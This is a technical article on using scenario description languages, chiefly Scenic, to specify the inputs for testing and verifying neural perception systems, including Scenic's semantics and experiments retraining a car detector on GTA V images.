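# Scenario description languages as input specifications for perception systems

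## Why perception systems lack an input specification

A scenario description language is a programming language for describing physical situations, including which objects are present, where they are, how they move, and what the weather and lighting are like. One program describes a set of situations and a probability distribution over them. The main example is Scenic, developed by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. A simulator turns each situation into an image, and engineers feed the images to a perception system. This is the part of a car, aircraft or robot that turns data from cameras or other sensors into estimates such as "there is a car 20 metres ahead". Its core is usually a neural network trained on examples.

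Scenario description languages fill a gap in the engineering of perception systems. Nobody has managed to write down, in terms of the images themselves, which inputs a perception system must handle.

### Formal specifications

A formal specification is a precise mathematical statement of what a system is supposed to do. It commonly consists of a pre-condition, which describes the inputs the system must handle, and a post-condition, which describes what must be true of the output for each input. For a program that sorts lists, the pre-condition is that the input is a finite list of whole numbers, and the post-condition is that the output contains the same numbers in ascending order. A reader can judge whether this is the right specification without looking at the code.

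Formal verification tries to determine by algorithm whether a system meets its specification. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes it as a procedure with three inputs: a model S of the system, a model E of its environment, and a property Φ. The output is yes or no, and a "no" usually comes with a counterexample, a case in which the system violates Φ. Integrated circuit designers routinely use such methods.

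The same methods work on neural networks whose inputs have a meaning. The standard case is ACAS Xu, a family of 45 small networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft to prevent collisions. Each has 300 neurons and five inputs that describe the state of the aircraft, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), the report on a yearly contest between verification tools. An engineer can write a property of such a network as a few inequalities that state what condition the output must satisfy when the inputs lie in given ranges. But *CAMUS* (Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues, 2019) points out that this example skips perception. The network receives the position of the intruding aircraft as a number, so it doesn't have to find the aircraft in an image.

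### What a specification over pixels would need

Seshia and colleagues use the running example of an automatic emergency brake whose camera produces colour images of 1000 by 600 pixels. Each image is a list of 1.8 million whole numbers from 0 to 255. There are 256 to the power of 1.8 million such lists, and almost all of them look like noise. A pre-condition for "an image of a road with a car" would be a formula that is true of every list that shows a road with a car, regardless of the lighting or the car's colour, distance and angle, and false of all others.

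Perception systems lack an input specification partly because the terms needed to write one are hard to define. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), a study of the car industry's safety standard ISO 26262, considers a logical definition of "pedestrian". The definition relies on other concepts that also need defining, and no complete definition of them exists. Pixel values can't serve as the basic terms instead, because a single pixel value has no meaning that a logical formula could use.

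Defining the post-condition is circular. To state that the network found every pedestrian, the formula must refer to the number and positions of the pedestrians in the image. As Girard-Satabin and colleagues observe, a method that could determine these for any image without error would already be the perception system we want. In the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) similarly remarks that if we had a written definition for telling dogs from cats, we would probably not need the network.

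The argument that perception systems lack an input specification rests on practice, not on a theorem. Seshia and colleagues call the specification task "extremely difficult, if not impossible". A set of all car images may well exist in the abstract, but it lacks a description that a person can write, read and check independently of the network under test.

Labelled data is often the only specification of correct behaviour that developers of a perception system have. Developers collect images, and people label each one with the right answer. These labels specify the right answer only for the images in the collection.

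### Small pixel changes around known images

Many verification researchers settled on robustness because they needed a property they could formalize. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) explains that the field had not addressed how to characterize a set of images, so it largely kept to properties that do not require such a characterization.

Robustness in this sense starts from a labelled image x₀ and a radius ε. The ball B(x₀, ε) is the set of all images whose pixel values are all within ε of those in x₀. Other norms, or ways of measuring distance, give balls of other shapes. The network must give the same answer on every image in the ball. This requirement is exact, and for networks of moderate size a tool can often prove or refute it. The radii are small. For example, one benchmark that Kaulen and colleagues describe uses 1/255 on small photographs,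 which is a single step on the usual brightness scale. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the latest edition of the contest.

A proof of this kind has little bearing on rain, shadows or occlusion (one object hiding another). It covers only the ball around one photograph, and a photograph of the same junction an hour later lies outside it. Enlarging the ball does not help. Suppose a shadow darkens a patch of road from brightness 160 to 80. A ball containing the shadowed image needs a radius of at least 80. If all pixel values in the original lie between 40 and 200, that ball also contains a uniform grey image of brightness 120, with no road or car in it. A network that still reported a car in the grey image would meet the requirement but be wrong.

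Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* that a large enough ball may contain the images that a change in the physical scene produces, but it drops the constraints that tie the pixels to one another, so the resulting bounds are too loose to prove anything. They therefore calculated how the image of a flat surface changes when the camera moves, and verified networks against exactly those changes. For a network that reads handwritten digits, they could certify 76% of the test images when the camera turned sideways by up to 1°, 25% at up to 5°, and none at 10°. For a classifier that tells a pilot whether the runway is visible, they could certify only 16% of the test images for camera shifts of 10 centimetres and 1% for rotations of 1°, and a camera on an aircraft moves more than this. The networks may still classify uncertified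 images correctly, and the developers of the runway classifier had not trained it for robustness.

Part of the remedy is to measure changes to an image in units other than pixel distance. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019) writes the altered image as g(x, ε₁, …, εₖ), where each εᵢ is a quantity such as a hue shift, a brightness change or a rotation angle. It bounds the εᵢ and lets the pixels change as much as g makes them. The ranges it could certify were two to three orders of magnitude larger than those obtained by converting the same changes into pixel distances. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) takes a similar approach with a "model of natural variation" G(x, δ), because natural variation often makes an image look quite different from the original.

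All of these methods are limited because they edit an existing photograph. Mohapatra and colleagues model occlusion as a square patch at a chosen position in the image. Durand and colleagues assume that nothing comes between the camera and the flat surface. A truck that pulls in front of a car hides part of it, casts a shadow on the rest and is reflected in a wet road. Getting those pixels right requires knowing where the truck, the car and the sun are.

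### Scenes, renderers and notation

The solution is to describe the world in front of the camera and have a computer generate the image. A scene is one concrete configuration of objects and conditions, including positions, headings, colours, weather and time of day. Each variable of the scene that has a meaning in the world is a semantic parameter, and the set of all scenes that these parameters can describe is the semantic input space, sometimes called the semantic or abstract feature space. A car on a flat road might need two numbers for its position and one for its heading, so a scene with several cars takes perhaps a few dozen numbers, compared with 1.8 million for the image. The renderer is the part of a simulator that turns a scene into an image.

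The notation is as follows.

- s is a scene.
- h stands for the renderer settings that lie outside the scenario program, such as surface textures, the shapes of the car models, the treatment of reflections and the sensor noise.
- R(s, h) is the image that the renderer makes from s and h.
- N is the network under test, and N(R(s, h)) is its output on that image.
- Φ(s, N(R(s, h))) is the requirement, which compares the output with the true values in s.

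If N estimates the distance to the car ahead and d(s) is the true distance in the scene, a requirement could be |N(R(s, h)) − d(s)| ≤ 2 metres. Every symbol in this requirement has a definition, and writing it does not require defining "car" in terms of pixels.

Girard-Satabin and colleagues proposed a requirement of this form, except that their configuration s holds every variable the simulator needs, potentially thousands or millions. A scenario program specifies far fewer, and the rest go into h. The choice of which variables to specify can matter a great deal. They describe a fatal crash in which, according to the manufacturer, the camera of a partly self-driving car failed to distinguish a white truck from a bright sky. A human test designer would probably not have thought of that combination. If truck colour and sky brightness are both semantic parameters, the semantic input space includes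 the combination even if nobody thought of it. If the program leaves out truck colour, the renderer's defaults determine it, and the generated scenes may never include a white truck.

The scene s already contains the correct label for R(s, h), whereas somebody has to mark the cars in a photograph by hand or measure their distance on the road. However, "pedestrian" now means whatever shape the simulator draws for a pedestrian, so the requirement is only as good as that drawing. The scene also includes objects the camera cannot see, such as a car entirely behind a truck, and a sensible requirement has to exempt them.

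### Every scene, or most scenes

A scenario program P defines a probability distribution over scenes. Its support, supp(P), is the set of scenes that it can generate at all, however rarely. This allows two different claims about a network, for given renderer settings h:

- the universal claim: Φ(s, N(R(s, h))) holds for every s in supp(P);
- the probabilistic claim: if s is a random scene from P, then Φ(s, N(R(s, h))) holds with probability at least 1 − δ, for a stated small δ.

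A single counterexample refutes the universal claim, whatever probabilities the program assigns, while the probabilistic claim allows some failures and depends on those probabilities. *VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) presents a toolkit that searches scenes for failures and describes a test of a simulated car that had to steer around traffic cones and a disabled vehicle. The search found that the network failed to detect the cones when the vehicle behind them was orange, and the car crashed. Suppose the vehicle is orange in one scene out of a thousand, and the network fails on all of those scenes and succeeds on the rest. Then the probabilistic claim is true for δ = 0.01, but the universal claim is false. A tester who draws 300 scenes at random has about a three in four chance of seeing no orange vehicle.

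Sampling cannot prove the universal claim when a parameter is continuous. Mohapatra and colleagues describe an attacker who rotates an image by a million different angles between 0° and 90°. Even if the attack fails at 30° and at 30.00009°, some angle between the two may still fool the network. A proof has to cover the whole interval, and here it also has to cover the renderer R, because R is part of the requirement. Girard-Satabin and colleagues carried out such a proof for a toy driving example. Dreossi and colleagues treat the simulator as a black box so that their toolkit works with simulators used in industry, which limits them to search and sampling.

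Either claim needs a source of inputs, and there are three candidates. A finite test set lists individual images with their labels. A scenario program with a renderer describes the scenes in readable text, and R and h determine their appearance. A trained generator is a neural network that has learned from data to produce images from a small input vector. It replaces the renderer and can be joined to the tested network for a proof, as in *Generate and Verify* (2020).

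### The Verified AI programme

The scenario program comes from a wider research agenda that Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry set out in a July 2016 white paper and revised in 2017 and 2020. Its goal is what they call Verified AI, meaning AI-based systems with strong, ideally provable, assurances that they meet mathematically specified requirements. They identify five obstacles: modelling the environment, writing the specification, modelling systems that learn, building algorithms that scale, and designing systems that are correct by construction.

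The second version of Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) proposed that an engineer who cannot specify the object detector specify the vehicle instead, by requiring it to keep a minimum distance from every object while it moves. This requirement does not refer to any learned component. Dreossi and colleagues follow this advice, and their requirement in the traffic cone example concerns the path of the car. Scenes also make it possible to specify the perception component alone, with a requirement that compares N's output with the true values in s, but this specification covers only rendered images.

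In the scheme of S, E and Φ, the scenario program is a model of the environment, E. Verification engineers have traditionally let the environment do anything that a few constraints allow, which is safe because it leaves out no real behaviour. Seshia and colleagues argue that in road traffic this produces too many spurious bug reports, and that many AI-based systems rest on assumptions about how often things happen. Both points favour a probabilistic model. Seshia and colleagues add that such probabilities are estimates, and that it may be impossible to list all the variables in the environment of a system like a self-driving car. A scenario program cannot remove that difficulty, but it lets other people read and challenge the variables, ranges and probabilities that its author chose.

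## How a Scenic program defines a distribution over scenes

Scenic is a probabilistic programming language, so its statements can make random choices. Fremont, Yue and colleagues (2019) introduced it for static scenes in *Scenic*, and Fremont, Kim and colleagues extended it to objects that move and act in a second *Scenic* paper. Their motivating example is generating images of 12 cars on a road. Placing the cars uniformly at random leaves some facing sideways or backwards and some overlapping. To get bumper-to-bumper traffic, an engineer has to specify the regularities of traffic and leave the rest to chance, which takes about 20 lines of Scenic.

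### A six-line program

The following program uses the syntax of Scenic 3, the current major version. It describes an oncoming car as seen from another car.

```
model scenic.simulators.gta.model
ego = new Car
other = new Car offset by (Range(-6, 6), Range(20, 40)),
    with viewAngle 30 deg,
    facing Range(-5, 5) deg relative to roadDirection
require other can see ego
```

Scenic itself has only general geometric concepts, so line 1 loads a world model, a library that describes what a particular simulator contains. Here the simulator is the video game Grand Theft Auto V (GTA V), and its library supplies the class `Car`, the region `road`, and `roadDirection`, which gives the direction of traffic at each point on the road.

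Line 2 creates a car named `ego`. The ego object is the reference point of the scene, and the simulator renders the image from its position. The line gives no position, so the car takes the default for its class, which places it at a uniformly random point on the road, facing along the road.

Line 3 adds a second car. `Range(20, 40)` is the uniform distribution between 20 and 40. `offset by` sets the second car's position relative to the ego car, in the ego car's coordinates, so the second car is up to 6 metres to the left or right and 20 to 40 metres ahead.

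Line 4 gives the second car a field of view 30° wide. This has no effect on the image, but line 6 uses it.

Line 5 turns the second car up to 5° away from the direction of traffic at its position. Without `relative to roadDirection`, the angle would be a compass heading, so the car would face within 5° of north regardless of the road's direction.

Line 6 is a requirement that keeps only the scenes in which the ego car lies in the second car's field of view, so the second car must face within about 15° of the ego car. Line 5 also keeps the second car's heading close to the direction of traffic, so the ego car must be somewhere with oncoming traffic. As Scenic's tutorial points out, this rules out one-way roads. Without the requirement, the programmer would have to work out every position on the map that leaves room for an oncoming car 20 to 40 metres ahead.

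Fremont and colleagues built three more requirements into the language. Every object must lie inside the workspace (the region available to the scenario), no two objects may overlap, and every object must be visible from the ego car. A program can switch these requirements off for individual objects.

### Classes, defaults and world models

The six lines contain only three random quantities: two offsets and an angle. The world model supplies the others. In the GTA V library, the type of car is uniform over 13 models, and its colour follows statistics on real cars. The time of day is uniform over 24 hours. The weather is one of 14 types, and rain is less likely than sunshine. All of these are semantic parameters, so readers need both the program and the library to know the distribution.

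A class lists the properties of a kind of object and gives each a default value, which may be random. Scenic evaluates the default again for each new object, so the two cars get independent colours. A default can also refer to another property. For example, the default width of a `Car` is the width of its model, so choosing a bus model also sets the width to that of a bus.

Defaults can also narrow a range that the program states explicitly. The GTA V definition of `Car`, printed in an appendix to *Scenic* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020), limits a car's view to 30 metres. An object is visible from another if any part of its bounding box lies within the other's field of view, so the built-in visibility requirement removes every scene in which the whole second car is more than 30 metres away. If the cars are 5 metres long, the centre of the second car can be at most about 32 metres ahead,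 although line 3 gives a limit of 40. To get the full range, the programmer has to extend the view of both cars, because line 6 applies the same 30-metre limit to the second car.

A program and its scenes can also diverge because of errors in the map. GTA V provides no explicit map, so Fremont and colleagues derived one from a bird's-eye picture of the game world. The derived map was imperfect, and some scenes placed cars on pavements or central reservations, which the word `road` in the program appears to rule out. The researchers removed those images by hand.

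To connect Scenic to a new simulator, a developer writes a world model and an interface that translates scenes into the simulator's input format. Some world models don't depend on a particular simulator. The driving library, for example, loads road networks from standard map formats and provides generic cars and pedestrians. Fremont and colleagues used it to run the same program in two simulators, CARLA and LGSVL. In the notation R(s, h), the program for s stays the same, while the renderer R and its settings h change.

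### Specifiers and their order

Specifiers, such as `offset by`, `facing` and `with`, each set one or more properties of an object, and a programmer can list them in any order. Fremont and colleagues designed them to match the many ways people describe a position. "Three metres left of the taxi" and "one lane left of the taxi" are different places if the taxi stands at an angle to its lane, and "ten metres behind the taxi" may refer to the taxi's own axis or to the observer's line of sight. Scenic has separate expressions for these cases.

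The specifiers of an object often depend on one another. If a car is half a metre left of the kerb, its right-hand edge is half a metre from the kerb, but its `position` is its centre. The position therefore depends on the width, which depends on the model. In an ordinary programming language, the programmer would choose the model first, calculate the position from it, and then create the car. Scenic works out the order itself:

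1. It collects the properties that the class and the specifiers mention, and reports an error if two specifiers with equal claim set the same property.
2. It uses the class defaults for properties that no specifier sets.
3. It builds a graph that links each property to the properties it depends on, and reports an error if the graph contains a cycle.
4. It evaluates the specifiers in an order that makes every value available before another specifier needs it.

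In the six-line program, the angle in line 5 depends on the direction of the road at the car's position, so Scenic calculates the position first. Dependencies can also form a cycle. If a car is both `left of` a bare point and `facing roadDirection`, its position depends on its heading, which determines which side is left, and its heading depends on the road direction at its position. Scenic rejects this program before it samples any scene.

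Scenic 3 uses numbered priorities to resolve most conflicts between specifiers. In the tutorial's example, an object 100 metres ahead of a plane takes the plane's orientation by default. If the program adds `on ground`, the object takes the ground's orientation instead. An explicit orientation overrides both.

Scenic draws a random value once, when the program assigns it to a variable, and every later use of the variable repeats that value. After `x = Range(0, 1)`, the pair `(x, x)` therefore always lies on the diagonal of the unit square. If a program stores a random angle in a variable and uses it for two cars, both cars deviate from the road by the same angle. To get independent angles, the programmer can use `resample` for the second car.

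### Global parameters and mutation

Some semantic parameters, called global parameters, apply to the whole scene. For example, `param weather = 'RAIN'` sets the weather, and replacing `'RAIN'` with a distribution would make it random. Scenic passes global parameters to the simulator without interpreting them. A program can set any parameter that the simulator exposes, and in some uses a search algorithm chooses the values. Anything the simulator does not expose remains in h. In GTA V, for example, a program can set the overall colour of a car but cannot change the shape of the car models.

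If an engineer has found a scene on which a network fails and has written it as a program with exact coordinates, adding the line `mutate` generates random variations of that scene. By default, Scenic adds normally distributed noise to each object's position and heading, with a standard deviation of 1 metre for each position coordinate and 5° for the heading. `mutate taxi by 2` doubles the noise for the object `taxi`.

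Scenic adds the noise after it runs the rest of the program and before it checks the requirements. If the six-line program ended with `mutate other`, the second car could be closer than 20 metres, because Scenic does not check the range in line 3 again. Normally distributed noise also has no upper limit, so the support of the mutated program includes every position and heading of the second car that the requirements allow. Noise of more than 5 metres in a given coordinate occurs only about once in 1.7 million scenes. Such rare scenes make little difference to the probabilistic claim about a network, but the universal claim now covers a much larger set. An engineer who wants a limit to still hold after mutation has to write it as a requirement.

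### Objects that move and act

For a moving object, the program also specifies a behaviour. A behaviour is a function that runs alongside the simulation and issues actions, such as setting the throttle or switching on the headlights. Time advances in steps. Scenic's *Execution of Dynamic Scenarios* explains that a behaviour pauses whenever it takes an action or waits, and Fremont and colleagues specify that it resumes one step later. The following behaviour keeps a car still until the ego car comes close, and then makes it drive along its lane:

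```
behavior PullOut(gap):
    while (distance from self to ego) > gap:
        wait
    do FollowLaneBehavior()
```

Interrupts let a programmer add a complication to an existing behaviour without rewriting it. For example, a car can follow its lane, brake fully whenever an object is less than 5 metres away, and then resume where it left off. A program can also combine whole scenarios, for instance by choosing at random between a driver who runs a red light, a pedestrian who crosses illegally and a parked car. Scenic chooses only among scenarios whose preconditions hold. The parked car needs a hard shoulder, so on a road without one, the other two scenarios have a 50% chance each if their own preconditions hold.

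`if` statements and loops can depend on random values inside behaviours, according to Scenic's *Dynamic Scenarios*, but not elsewhere, which makes sampling more efficient. Scenic makes the random choices in a behaviour while the simulation runs. In one example from Fremont and colleagues, Scenic picks a car's safety distance, between 4 and 7 metres, once at the start, and picks a slightly different braking strength at every step in which the car brakes.

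Formally, a Scenic program with moving agents outputs a scene, which is the starting state, and a policy, which is a function that maps the history so far to the agents' next actions. Scenic contains no physics, so the trajectories depend on the program, the simulator and the system under test. A reader can check from the program how far from a junction a car starts and when it brakes, but not how far it will slide.

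Requirements can also apply over time. A condition under `require always` must hold at every step of a simulation, and one under `require eventually` must hold at some step. Scenic discards any simulation that breaks such a requirement, which can hide failures of the system under test. Suppose a program contains `require eventually ego in intersection`, and the tested car stops short of the intersection because its detector reports an obstacle that does not exist. Scenic discards the simulation, so the failure never appears in the results. Such requirements are safer when they restrict only the other agents.

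### From program to distribution

Scenic's semantics, the mathematical definition of what a program means, has two parts. First, imagine running the program while ignoring its requirements. Each random choice has a probability, or a probability density if the quantity is continuous, and the product over all choices is the probability of the run. This gives a distribution f over scenes. Second, discard the runs that violate a `require` statement and rescale the rest so that their probabilities add up to 1. If A is the set of scenes that satisfy the requirements, and Z is the probability of A under f, the program's distribution is

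P(s) = f(s)/Z if s is in A, and P(s) = 0 otherwise.

Fremont and colleagues illustrate this with a single number. The statement `x = Range(0, 1)` gives x a density of 1 between 0 and 1, and `require x > 0.5` removes the lower half of the interval. The upper half has probability Z = 0.5, so the rescaled density there is 1/0.5 = 2, and x is uniform between 0.5 and 1.

In larger programs, a requirement can change the distribution of quantities that it does not mention. In the six-line program, the ego car starts at a uniformly random point on the road. Suppose that half of the road network is straight and half is winding, and that a random placement of the second car satisfies all requirements 20% of the time on straight roads and 5% of the time on winding ones. Then Z = 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.125, and 0.1/0.125 = 80% of the generated scenes are on straight roads. The ego car's position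 in these scenes is therefore not uniform over the road, even though the library's default is uniform. To estimate how often a perception network fails on a program's scenes, a tester has to use the rescaled distribution.

The support is easier to determine from the program's text because it depends on the ranges and the requirements, but not on the weights inside a range. Checking whether a labelled scene from real driving data lies in the support is called a membership query, and researchers have built a separate algorithm for it.

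### Soft requirements

A program can also include soft requirements, which don't have to hold in every scene. For example, `require[0.9] B` is meant to make B hold in at least 90% of scenes, where B might be "a car is driving on the right-hand side of the road". Fremont and colleagues define `require[p] B` as an ordinary requirement that Scenic enforces with probability p and otherwise ignores.

This definition does not specify what happens after Scenic rejects a scene, and there are two possibilities. Let q be the probability that B holds when Scenic does not enforce it.

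If Scenic decides once whether to enforce B and keeps that decision until it finds an acceptable scene, then B is certain with probability p and has its usual probability q otherwise. In total, B holds with probability

p + (1 − p)q,

which is never less than p.

If Scenic makes the decision again after every rejection, the calculation changes. An attempt in which B is true always succeeds, and this happens with probability q. An attempt in which B is false succeeds only if Scenic is not enforcing B, which has probability (1 − q)(1 − p). An attempt therefore succeeds with probability q + (1 − q)(1 − p) = 1 − p + pq, and among the successful attempts B holds with probability

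q/(1 − p + pq).

This is less than p whenever q is less than p/(1 + p), because Scenic rejects an attempt only when it enforces B. It decides again on each attempt whether to enforce B, so the accepted attempts are disproportionately ones in which it did not.

| p | q | B holds if the decision is kept | B holds if the decision is redrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 55% | 18% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 95% | 91% |
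| 0.9 | 0.1 | 91% | 53% |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 90% | 9% |

The difference is largest for rare conditions, which most need a soft requirement. The published sources differ on which calculation applies. In the formal rules in Fremont and colleagues' 2020 appendix, the decision to enforce B is one of the random choices in a run. Discarding the runs that violate a requirement and rescaling the probabilities of the rest then gives the second formula. The appendix also states that B will hold with probability at least p, but this does not follow from those rules when q is small.

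The documented sampling procedure gives the first formula. According to Scenic's *Scene Generation*, Scenic decides in step 1 which requirements to enforce and returns to step 2 after a rejection, so it keeps the same decision. Users can therefore rely on the documentation's statement that B holds with probability "at least p", but the 2020 rules give a different distribution for the same program. If the program also has hard requirements, q is the probability of B among the scenes that satisfy them.

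Even with the first formula, the guarantee concerns probability, so a set of 100 scenes sampled from a program with `require[0.9] B` may contain fewer than 90 in which B holds. A soft requirement with p below 1 also leaves the support unchanged, so it does not affect the universal claim about a network.

### Rejection sampling and pruning

Scenic generates scenes by rejection sampling. It draws values for all random quantities, checks the requirements, and starts again if any fails. This produces exactly the distribution the semantics defines, and it works for any requirement a computer can check. A program with only hard requirements needs 1/Z attempts per scene on average, which is eight for the invented road network above.

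Fremont and colleagues report that every reasonable program they tried needed at most several hundred attempts per scene, which took a few seconds. If a requirement is impossible to satisfy, pure rejection sampling never ends, so Scenic's standard scene-generation function raises an error after 2,000 failed attempts. The error alone does not show whether the requirement is impossible to satisfy or just rarely satisfied. If one attempt in 300 succeeds, about one call in 800 still fails by chance. If one in 2,000 succeeds, 37% of calls fail.

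The limit also affects soft requirements. Suppose p = 0.9, the condition holds in one scene out of 2,000, and a script retries after each failed call. Nearly all failures occur in calls that enforce the condition, and each retry makes a new random choice about whether to enforce it. The condition therefore holds in about 85% of the scenes that the script collects, below the required 90%.

Pruning reduces the number of wasted attempts. Before sampling, Scenic analyses how the random quantities depend on one another and removes positions that would certainly violate a requirement. Since rejection would have eliminated those positions anyway, the final distribution stays the same. There are four methods:

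- **Containment.** If an object must lie entirely within a region, its centre cannot be too close to the edge. For a car 2 metres wide on a road 7 metres wide, Scenic can exclude a strip of 1 metre along each side, or two sevenths of the area.
- **Orientation.** This method needs a limit on the distance between two objects and a constraint on their relative heading. If one car must face another that is at most 40 metres away, Scenic can drop every piece of road that has no road in the opposite direction within 40 metres.
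- **Size.** If a group of objects needs a certain width, such as three lanes of traffic, Scenic looks for pieces of road that are too narrow for it. It keeps only those parts of them that are close enough to another piece of road to hold the rest of the group.
- **Reachability.** If a car must reach a junction within T seconds and cannot drive faster than S metres per second, it has to start within S × T metres of the junction. With a limit of 10 seconds and 15 metres per second, Scenic can exclude all starting points more than 150 metres away.

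These methods reduced the number of attempts by a factor of 3 or more in some of the experiments by Fremont and colleagues. They depend on the ban on random `if` statements outside behaviours, which lets Scenic determine how quantities are related before it runs the program. Scenic did not apply the same analysis to behaviours. If a simulation breaks a requirement late in a run, that run's computing time is lost.

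### Scenic 3 and the current release

Earlier versions of Scenic described a flat world in which each object was a rectangle with a position and a single heading. A robot vacuum cleaner could not be under a table, because their rectangles would overlap. These versions also treated a car hidden completely behind a truck as visible if it was within the viewing angle and distance, so a tester could penalize a detector for missing a car that did not appear in the image.

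According to Scenic's list of changes, version 3 added three-dimensional geometry, precise object shapes and requirements over time. A program can load an object's shape from a mesh file, a standard type of file for three-dimensional models, and set the object's orientation with three angles. Scenic 3 determines visibility by tracing rays between objects, so it accounts for objects that hide others. It also has a concise syntax for placing one object on another. In the Scenic tutorial, `on chair` puts a cone at a random point on the upper surface of a chair and tilts it to match the surface there. Requirements over time can use linear temporal logic, a formal notation for statements such as "the light stays red until the car has stopped".

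Scenic 3 broke compatibility with some older programs. The developers keep programs compatible across minor versions, such as 2.1 to 2.5, but not necessarily across major versions, such as 2.x to 3.0. Scenic 3 retains a two-dimensional mode for older libraries, which the six-line program needs because the GTA V class `Car` sets a single heading.

Scenic 3.1.1 is available from PyPI, the public index of Python packages, which dates the latest release to 7 May 2026. According to its release notes, Scenic 3.1.0 added an interface to the driving simulator MetaDrive, an experimental way to describe sensors in CARLA and MetaDrive, and a command that saves measurements from a simulation directly to files. It also corrected two errors that affected the meaning of existing programs. In the driving library, objects on hard shoulders or inside junctions could receive a heading of 0, which is north,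 instead of the direction of traffic. The default velocity of an object was always zero, even if the program gave it a speed. In both cases, the same program text defined different scenes before and after the correction, so a scenario program is a complete specification only together with the version of Scenic and the world model that its author used.

### OpenSCENARIO DSL and M-SDL

In 2020 the company Foretellix published the Measurable Scenario Description Language (M-SDL), the forerunner of OpenSCENARIO DSL, a standard from the car industry body ASAM. Like Scenic, M-SDL lets an engineer state constraints and build large scenarios from small ones. According to Fremont and colleagues, who designed Scenic, probability distributions are fundamental in Scenic but optional in M-SDL, and Scenic expresses geometric constraints at a higher level. They also say that M-SDL is specific to driving,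 while researchers have used Scenic for aircraft and a Mars rover as well. Their comparison does not cover OpenSCENARIO DSL.

Whether a scenario description specifies probabilities affects which claims a tester can make. A constraint such as "10 to 20 metres from the start of the route" defines the permitted values but not how often each should occur. Unless the engineer also specifies a distribution, the measured failure rate depends on how the tool chooses values.

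Constraint solving has an advantage when requirements conflict. In an example from Foretellix's documentation, its tool checks a file with one constraint on a vehicle's position at the start of the scenario and another on its position at the end. The tool reports that the constraints contradict each other and gives the line number of each.

The languages also differ in who can inspect the software that runs them. Fremont and colleagues published Scenic's source code and example programs, so a reviewer can check how the software interprets a phrase such as `can see`. OpenSCENARIO DSL is separate from the tools that execute it, and Foretellix's scenario generator is a commercial product. A reviewer without access to that generator can read the constraints in a scenario file, but cannot tell from the file alone how the generator selects among the permitted values.

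## Testing and retraining a car detector on video game images

In 2019 Fremont and colleagues used Scenic to test, retrain and debug SqueezeDet, a neural network that draws boxes around the cars in a road image. Newer detectors have since overtaken SqueezeDet, so its scores matter little now. The three experiments are still useful because an engineer can repeat their designs with any detector and any simulator.

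The images came from Grand Theft Auto V. The game has no format for describing scenes, so the researchers wrote a plugin that calls the game's internal functions to place the cars and camera and set the time and weather. Unless a program specified otherwise, car models, colours, time and weather followed the defaults of the GTA V library.

The researchers measured the detector's accuracy by precision, the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall, the share of cars that the detector finds. A predicted box is correct if its overlap with the true box is more than half of the total area the two boxes cover. If an image shows one car and the detector draws three boxes, one of them correct, precision is 33.3% and recall is 100%. The researchers averaged both measures over all images in a test set.

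### Bright days and rainy nights

For the first experiment, Fremont and colleagues wrote four general programs, for scenes with one, two, three and four cars. The programs required only that each car face within 10° of the road direction. The researchers trained SqueezeDet on 1,000 images from each program and tested it on 50 new images from each. They then fixed the time and weather in the programs, using noon and sun in one version and midnight and rain in the other.

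| Test images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| General | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Sunny, noon | 85.7% | 94.3% |
| Rainy, midnight | 72.8% | 92.8% |

Recall hardly changed on rainy nights because the detector still found the cars, but it drew more boxes that were badly placed or contained no car. The researchers suggest that the training set contained too few rainy nights, since the world model makes rain less likely than sunshine, but they did not test this by adding more. The experiment also changed darkness and rain together, so the results don't show which one caused the extra errors. Two more programs, one for a dry midnight and one for a rainy noon, would have separated their effects.

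### Adding more of a hard case

The second experiment concerned cars that partly hide other cars. Its program places one car in view of the camera and another 4 to 10 metres behind it along the line of sight, shifted 1.25 to 2.75 metres to the left or right so that part of it stays visible.

As a baseline, the researchers used 5,000 images from Driving in the Matrix, a data set another group collected by letting the game's own software drive and taking screenshots at intervals. They replaced 250 of these images, or 5%, with images from the overlap program and trained the network again. The table gives averages over eight training runs.

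| Training set | Precision, Matrix test | Recall, Matrix test | Precision, overlap test | Recall, overlap test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 Matrix images | 72.9% | 37.1% | 62.8% | 65.7% |
| 4,750 Matrix, 250 overlap | 73.1% | 37.0% | 68.9% | 67.3% |

Precision on overlapping cars rose by 6.1 points, and performance on the original test set stayed the same. Results varied considerably between runs, with a reported spread of ±6.1 points before the change and ±3.2 after it. If these are standard deviations, the gain is about 2.5 times its standard error, which is decent but not overwhelming evidence. An appendix reports a firmer result using average precision, a metric that combines precision and recall. It rose from 61.7 to 65.8 on overlapping cars, with much less variation between runs, and again did not change on the original test set.

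The researchers repeated the experiment with their own general two-car program as the baseline. This time the network's weakness was recall. It found 95.7% of cars in general two-car scenes but only 82.1% in overlapping ones. Recall on overlapping cars rose to 86.9% when overlap images made up 10% of the training set, to 89.7% at 20%, and to 90.1% at 30%. Recall on general scenes did not fall.

A scenario program used in this way no longer describes how often things happen on a road. The engineer deliberately makes a hard case more common than it is, because simulated images are easy to generate but training time is limited. The same distribution would be a poor basis for the probabilistic claim about a network, which needs realistic frequencies. The overlap test images came from the same program as the overlap training images, so the experiment shows improvement only for one car behind another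 at 4 to 10 metres. It did not test cars behind trucks or pedestrians.

### Debugging a single failure

The third experiment started from an image of a single car, seen from behind at a slight angle, in which the network from the first experiment had detected three cars. Fremont and colleagues wrote the scene as a program and made nine variants, each holding some features fixed and varying others. They rendered 150 images from each variant.

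| What the program varied | Precision |
|---|---|
| 1. Car model and colour | 80.3% |
| 2. Background | 50.5% |
| 3. Small changes to position, heading and colour | 62.8% |
| 4. Position, with the car staying close | 53.1% |
| 5. Position, with the same apparent angle | 58.9% |
| 6. Position and angle | 67.5% |
| 7. Background, model and colour | 61.3% |
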